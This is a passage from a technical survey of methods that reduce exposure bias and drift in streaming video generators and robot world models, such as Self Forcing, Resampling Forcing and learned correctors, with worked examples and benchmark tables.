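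Even with both measures, the visual difference from the true video, measured by LPIPS, rose from 0.047 for 128-frame rollouts to 0.091 for 512-frame rollouts. Jiang and colleagues therefore also start some practice runs close to the difficult part of a task, such as the moment before a grasp, so that the policy reaches it before many errors build up.

*FeelWorld* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a world model that predicts touch as well as vision, uses context noise with a standard deviation of only 0.007, set to approximate the model's own errors. The model doesn't receive the noise level, and its training also includes four-step rollouts on its own output. Over 80 steps, or about 13 seconds, LPIPS rose only from 0.055 to 0.062.

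Noise alone doesn't explain this stability, because a simpler version of the model with the same noise and rollout training still drifted. Ma and colleagues attribute the drift to the touch sensors, whose signals are meaningless when the robot isn't touching anything. The full model stops these signals from affecting its visual predictions until it predicts contact.

Context noise can also save time. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026) adds noise to the video history in half of its training examples, so that the model learns to choose actions from partly noisy video. The robot can then act on a predicted video that has been only half denoised, which halves the number of video denoising steps.

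Long rollouts remained difficult in late 2026. *Most of the Way There* (November 2026) adapts a general video model to predict the results of a robot's actions. Changing how much of the training went to each denoising level improved the model's scores without any new components, but they were still substantially lower on long rollouts than on the standard tests.

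## Streaming video: training on self-generated frames

Most video generators denoise all the frames of a clip together, so nobody can watch the beginning until the whole clip is ready. Wan2.1, an open video model with 1.3 billion parameters, takes 103 seconds to make a five-second clip on one AI chip. That is too slow for a live stream or a game, where later frames may also depend on what the user does next. A streaming model therefore generates a short chunk of frames at a time and uses its earlier chunks as context, much as GameNGen does.

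Adding noise to the true past frames prepares a streaming video model for some errors. But *Causal-rCM* (2026) points out that synthetic noise doesn't match the errors that build up in a real rollout. In video, these errors often appear as increasingly saturated colours or overly sharp edges. *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the model on frames it has generated itself.

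### How Self Forcing works

Huang and colleagues start with Wan2.1 and adapt it so that each chunk can read only itself and earlier chunks. A chunk contains three compressed frames, each of which stands for about four ordinary ones, so a five-second clip takes seven chunks. One training update works like this:

1. The program picks a text prompt and a random number of denoising steps, from one to four.
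2. The model generates the first chunk from noise, using that number of steps.
3. The model generates the next chunk in the same way, with its own earlier chunks as context, and continues until the clip is complete.
4. A loss compares the student's clips, as whole videos, with those of a larger teacher model.
5. Training adjusts the student to reduce the loss.

Suppose the prompt describes a dog running along a beach, and in the second chunk the model generates, the dog is slightly too far left and the sky slightly too orange. No recording continues from exactly these frames. *Sparse Forcing* (2026) describes this lack of matching targets as the main difficulty in reducing exposure bias in video. Using a real video of another dog as the target would push the model to make its own dog jump suddenly to a different position. Self Forcing doesn't need a correct third chunk, because its loss only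 compares the distribution of the student's videos with that of the teacher's.

### Comparing distributions instead of frames

For their main results, Huang and colleagues use distribution matching distillation (DMD). Like on-policy distillation for text, it minimizes the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence between student and teacher. Nobody can easily compute the probability of a whole video, so DMD estimates only the direction in which the student's clip should change. It adds noise to the finished clip, and two networks each estimate the clean version. One is the teacher, a 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1. The other, called the critic, keeps training on the student's latest videos. The change to the clip is proportional to

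teacher's estimate − critic's estimate.

Suppose, for example, that brightness averages 0 in the teacher's videos and 0.5 in the student's, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and the added noise also has a standard deviation of 1. The best estimate of a clip's brightness before noise was added is then halfway between the noisy value and the average. For a noisy value of 1.2, the teacher estimates 0.60 and the critic, using the student's average, estimates 0.85, so training darkens the clip by an amount proportional to the difference, 0.25. This adjustment is the same for every clip and disappears once the averages match.

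The push also corrects how much the student's videos vary. If the student's average were right but its standard deviation were only 0.5, the critic would estimate 0.24 for the same noisy value. The difference would be +0.36, and the push would make bright clips brighter and dark clips darker. A student whose videos already had the teacher's distribution would receive no push, which avoids Huszár's objection to mismatched targets.

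CausVid, an earlier streaming model, used the same kind of loss but made its training clips from noised true frames. It therefore trained the student to match the teacher on videos different from those the student would generate in use, which Huang and colleagues consider a critical flaw. They also tried two other ways of comparing distributions, including adversarial training, which Professor Forcing had applied to recurrent networks.

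### Making it affordable

Generating every training example step by step can be very slow, as it was with the original form of scheduled sampling. The slowdown is smaller for video because a clip has only seven chunks and the model processes everything within a chunk in parallel.

Using fewer denoising steps also reduces the computation per clip. An ordinary version of the model uses 50 steps per chunk and runs the network twice per step, which comes to 700 runs for a seven-chunk clip. With four steps and one run per step, a clip takes at most 28 runs, plus seven to store the finished chunks so they can be read later.

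To save memory, Huang and colleagues send gradients through only the last denoising step of each chunk and not into earlier chunks. The number of steps varies at random, so each of the four steps is sometimes the last and gets trained. As with the pushforward trick, the model learns to continue from its errors but learns little about which errors will cause trouble later. *Self Gradient Forcing* (2026) describes a related problem in which later losses train the model to read the internal values it stores for each finished chunk but not to store more useful ones.

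With DMD, Self Forcing took about 1.5 hours of training on 64 chips. Each update took about as long as with teacher forcing, partly because teacher forcing trains on all chunks in parallel, which requires special restrictions on what information each frame can use, and these slow the calculation. Training was also short because Self Forcing is only a final stage, applied to a base model that had already learned to make videos by ordinary parallel training.

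### Quality, speed and the effect of the context

VBench combines 16 automatic measures of picture quality, motion and agreement with the prompt into a score out of 100.

| Model | VBench score | Frames per second | Wait for the first frame (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1, whole clip at once | 84.26 | 0.78 | 103 |
| CausVid | 81.20 | 17.0 | 0.69 |
| Self Forcing, in chunks | 84.31 | 17.0 | 0.69 |
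| Self Forcing, one compressed frame at a time | 84.26 | 8.9 | 0.45 |

The videos play at 16 frames per second, and the version that works in chunks generates frames just fast enough to show them in real time. In a test with 1,003 prompts, people also preferred its videos to those of every other model compared, including Wan2.1.

Huang and colleagues then trained models with the same loss but different contexts. They ran the comparison twice, once generating one compressed frame at a time and once generating in chunks, because frame-by-frame generation feeds the output back three times as often.

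| Context in training | Score in chunks | Score one frame at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Clean true frames | 82.32 | 78.12 |
| Noised true frames | 82.76 | 80.56 |
| The model's own frames | 84.31 | 84.26 |

With more frequent feedback, the model trained on clean frames lost 4.2 points and the one trained on noised frames lost 2.2, while the Self Forcing model lost almost nothing. This is good evidence that the gain comes from reducing exposure bias, because a general improvement in picture quality would have helped about equally in both columns.

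### Redrawing true frames

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling* that Self Forcing's dependence on a good teacher makes it hard to train a streaming model from scratch. The teacher also processes a whole clip at once, so later frames can influence how it scores earlier ones. They give an example from LongLive, a streaming model trained with such a teacher, in which the level of milk in a glass rises and then falls while someone is still pouring.

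Their method, Resampling Forcing, needs no teacher. It damages a true video with the model's own errors:

1. The program adds noise to every chunk of a true video. Typically the mixture is about five-eighths picture and three-eighths noise.
2. The model removes the noise from the first chunk, which leaves a slightly wrong version of it.
3. The model redraws each later chunk in the same way, using the chunks it has already redrawn as context.
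4. With the redrawn chunks as context, the model trains on all the true chunks in parallel, using the ordinary diffusion loss.

The true next chunk is a fair target because the redrawn video still shows the same scene. The amount of noise controls how far the redrawn video can depart from the true one. With too little noise, the model is unprepared for its own errors, but with too much it learns to ignore earlier frames. Guo and colleagues first train with teacher forcing for 10,000 updates, since an untrained model's redrawn frames would be useless.

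They compared redrawing with adding noise, and with redrawing all the chunks at once so that errors could not pass from one chunk to the next.

| Errors in the training context | Temporal quality | Visual quality | Match to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 87.15 | 61.90 | 21.44 |
| Chunks redrawn all at once | 88.01 | 62.51 | 24.51 |
| Chunks redrawn in sequence | 90.46 | 64.25 | 25.26 |

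Redrawing in sequence worked best, so errors that build up from chunk to chunk seem to matter. For Duckworth and colleagues' dialogue model, by contrast, one pass of replacements had worked as well as ten.

Guo and colleagues also scored the visual quality of 15-second videos in three parts.

| Model | 0–5 seconds | 5–10 seconds | 10–15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self Forcing | 67.12 | 66.18 | 63.04 |
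| Resampling Forcing | 64.72 | 64.03 | 63.99 |
| LongLive | 66.56 | 67.05 | 67.17 |

Resampling Forcing starts lower but hardly declines. The small decline may have little to do with redrawing, because its training included 15-second videos, while Self Forcing's clips lasted only five seconds. LongLive, which also generates longer videos in training, doesn't decline at all.

### Does the true video show through?

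*OneFixer* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that redrawn frames are too accurate to stand in for frames from a real rollout. The noise hides only part of the true frame, and the model uses the part still visible to correct mistakes it would have kept in a real rollout.

As a rough illustration, suppose each chunk adds an error e and a real rollout passes on all earlier errors, so the total after 20 chunks is 20e. If the visible part of the true frame removes half of the inherited error each time, the total in the redrawn video never exceeds 2e, and the model would train only on small errors, however long the video.

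Jeon and colleagues tested this on a model that cleans up computer-rendered street views for a driving simulator. The model processes each chunk in a single denoising step and takes its own earlier output as input. When they replaced that output in training with redrawn true frames, the visual difference from the real video (LPIPS) rose from 0.117 to 0.158, and a measure of motion error rose from 158 to 189.

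This supports the objection, but the task is unusually suited to training on real rollouts. The rendered view shows where the road and the cars are, so the true frame remains the right target even when the earlier output was slightly wrong. A model that generates video from a text prompt has no such guide, and after a few seconds its rollout may show a different scene from the training video. Redrawing keeps the rollout close to the training video, but it does so by leaking information from that video into the redrawn frames.

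The results are good when a real rollout can be paired with the ground truth. Jeon and colleagues trained on sequences of 93 frames and tested on up to 900. In a simulator, a driving program caused collisions in 6.9 percent of runs with the cleaned-up views, compared with 10.6 percent with the original views and 10.7 percent when the same base model was trained with Self Forcing.

### Storing errors for later

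Saving the errors that the model already makes during ordinary training takes even less compute. *Stable Video Infinity* (2025) reuses the model's own errors to reduce drift, and Matrix-Game 3.0 (2026) adds stored errors to the past frames of an interactive world model. *Vorch-Director* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) refines this approach for videos with sound.

In diffusion training, the error between the model's estimate of a clean frame and the true frame is available without extra computation. Vorch-Director stores these errors with the noise level at which each arose. At high noise, the errors mostly affect the layout of the scene, and at low noise they affect fine detail. When the model trains at a given noise level, the program picks stored errors from within 0.05 of that level (on a scale from 0 to 1), multiplies them by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2, and adds them to the past frames.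 One second of the earlier video stays clean to give the model a reliable reference.

In use, the model reads the same finished frames throughout denoising, so their errors don't change with the noise level as they do under the matching. Matching might still help, because a misplaced object in the past frames probably does most harm while the model is forming the layout. The objection in *OneFixer* may also apply, since each stored error comes from an estimate whose input partly revealed the true frame.

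Zhang, Wu and colleagues scored how similar the shots of a story looked, with higher scores meaning more consistency. On 30 stories of about ten shots each, Vorch-Director scored 0.789, and the best of four other systems scored 0.590. On 16 longer stories of 22 shots, or about three minutes, Vorch-Director scored 0.627, below the 0.725 of StoryMem, a system without sound. But Vorch-Director's characters stayed closest to their first appearance, scoring 0.503 to StoryMem's 0.428.

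It is unclear how much the stored errors contributed. The systems use different base models, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues had not yet tested the method without noise matching. Vorch-Director also scored lowest on agreement with the text in both tests. A model that follows the prompt's scene changes less closely would produce shots that look more alike, even if drift did not improve.

### Longer than the training clips

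Training with Self Forcing on five-second clips prepares a model for the errors that arise in the first five seconds. In a longer video, the context can contain more accumulated error than it did in training. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that quality still falls in much longer videos, and *Rolling Forcing* (2025) describes error accumulation beyond the training length as severe.

The context can also become unfamiliar without containing any errors. To generate long videos quickly, Huang and colleagues keep only the most recent frames and drop the oldest. This initially caused severe flickering because the model had always had access to the first compressed frame in training, and that frame encodes a single image while the others each encode several. They fixed the flickering by training the model to generate the last chunk without access to the first. The model could then generate ten-second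 videos at 16.1 frames per second, compared with 4.6 if it recalculated the stored values each time the context moved.

Position numbers cause a similar problem. Many models number the frames to indicate their order, but a long video reaches numbers that never occurred in training. Zhang, Wu and colleagues restart the numbering for each new segment and use a separate label to mark the past frames.

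*Trajectory Forcing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on 30-second videos. In the table, drift is the difference in picture quality between the first and last five seconds. Temporal quality covers the consistency of the video and the amount of motion.

| Model | Drift | Temporal quality |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Forcing | 4.36 | 89.26 |
| CausVid | 2.72 | 83.97 |
| Self Forcing | 2.21 | 85.35 |
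| Trajectory Forcing | 1.38 | 90.39 |
| LongLive | 0.60 | 81.33 |
| Rolling Forcing | 0.56 | 82.04 |

LongLive and Rolling Forcing, the two models trained specifically for long videos, drift least. They also have the lowest temporal quality, which Wang, Chen and colleagues think is because the videos barely move. Errors have less opportunity to build up when the picture is nearly still.

### Correcting a model without retraining it

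In *Clean Forcing*, Wang, Shin and colleagues (2026) measured how generated history changes a model's predictions. They took a partly denoised chunk from a rollout and ran the model on it twice, once with the model's own earlier chunks as context and once with clean chunks from the same scene. Everything else was identical, so any difference between the predictions came from the history.

They repeated this with different random noise and calculated how much of the difference stayed the same:

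‖average difference‖² / (‖average difference‖² + variance of the difference).

The result was about 0.95, so the generated history shifted the predictions in nearly the same direction regardless of the noise. A model can learn to remove an error this consistent.

The base model can produce the clean history without real videos by generating a five-second clip all at once, with no feedback between chunks. For the generated history, it starts from the beginning of that clip and generates a second version chunk by chunk, and this version drifts.

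Wang, Shin and colleagues leave the base model's own parameters unchanged and add a small corrector, equal to 0.4 percent of their number. Training has three parts:

1. With the generated history as context, the corrected model learns to make the prediction that the original model makes with the clean history. Both predictions start from the same noisy chunk of the drifting video.
2. As in DAgger, the corrected model generates new videos, which join the training data.
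3. An extra loss penalizes the error that each corrected chunk causes in the next one. Its gradients pass from one chunk back to the previous one, which Self Forcing does not allow.

The target in the first part is the original model's response to the drifting chunk, so the video doesn't have to jump back to the clean version. When Wang, Shin and colleagues instead took the noisy chunk from a real video, that chunk could show a different scene from the generated history, and training increased the drift.

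In tests that extended existing clips by about 12 seconds, the first part alone removed 66 percent of the drift in colour saturation. Adding the second raised this to 70 percent, and adding the third raised it to 73 percent. The second and third parts together mattered more for picture quality late in the video, which scored 29.6 without the corrector, 36.9 with the first part alone and 60.5 with all three.

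The next table covers 50-second videos from 128 prompts. The drift score is the average picture quality of the first fifth of the video minus that of the whole video. If quality fell at a steady rate, this score would be 40 percent of the total fall.

| Model | Drift score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 11.27 |
| Base model with noise added to past frames in use | 12.05 |
| Corrector, no real videos | 1.65 |
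| Corrector, with 40 real videos | −0.16 |
| Self Forcing | 1.08 |

Training the corrector took about a day on one chip. The corrector doesn't slow generation because its weights can be merged into the base model. On a base model ten times as large, it lowered the drift score from 15.65 to 0.97.

Self Forcing also does well by this measure on videos ten times as long as those it was trained on. But when people compared the last ten seconds of the videos, they preferred the corrector trained with real clips to Self Forcing 84 percent of the time. In the examples Wang, Shin and colleagues show, the Self Forcing videos change colour late on. A score for picture quality may not reflect this change, because the frames can stay sharp when their colours are wrong.

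### When correction does harm

Wang, Shin and colleagues also applied their method to the model from *Self Forcing*, but the drift score rose from 1.08 to 8.3 and average picture quality fell from 69.3 to 47.5. In that model, the difference between predictions with clean and generated history was about ten times smaller to begin with, and only 65 to 80 percent of it was regular. The corrector probably introduced more error than it removed. Bangera and Gupta similarly found that noise training gave little benefit for networks that weren't amplifying errors much.

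Even when the corrector reduces drift, scenes tend to stay closer to their opening. Wang, Shin and colleagues suggest this is because most of their clean clips last only five seconds and change little. Self Forcing had low drift and its scenes changed more, but it used a larger teacher and far more training examples.

Giving the teacher clean future frames as well made the scenes progress further, but visibly blurred the videos. The corrector didn't receive those frames, so it had to learn an average of the possible futures, as a weather model does under squared error. Replacing the true future frames with ones the model had predicted removed much of the blur, but also some of the extra progress.

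### Colour shift and blur without a mismatch

Exposure bias may not explain all the drift. Wang, Chen and colleagues cite two 2026 papers, on the models Helios and HiAR, that report colour shift and blurring even after training has removed the mismatch between training and use. A model trained on its own frames still makes some error in each chunk, and that error can carry into later chunks.

Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is that the model in Self Forcing reads finished versions of the earlier chunks from the start of denoising each new one. Denoising settles the layout first and adds fine detail later, so details in the past frames can influence the new chunk before it has a layout.

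Their method saves the model's estimate of each chunk after every denoising step. The early estimates are coarse and the later ones detailed. When the new chunk has reached progress p, where 0 is pure noise and 1 is a clean picture, the model reads the saved estimates whose progress is closest to

γp/(1 + (γ − 1)p).

With γ = 2, a quarter-finished chunk reads estimates that were about 40 percent finished, and a half-finished chunk reads estimates that were about two-thirds finished. The context therefore stays slightly ahead of the new chunk. As γ grows, the formula approaches the usual method of always reading finished chunks.

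The model trains on its own rollouts with distribution matching distillation (DMD), as in Self Forcing. On five-second clips, the VBench score was 84.24 when the model always read finished chunks, 84.82 with γ = 1, 85.15 with γ = 2 and 85.13 with γ = 3. The method lowers the speed from 17 to 15 frames per second, just below the rate at which the videos play. All the tests used one base model, and some drift remained after 30 seconds.

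When Wang, Chen and colleagues instead added random noise to the finished chunks, the score fell to 83.95 with moderate noise and 83.87 with stronger noise, so the gain didn't come simply from making the context less exact. When a model already trains on its own frames, noise hides useful detail without adding a kind of error that the model must learn to handle.
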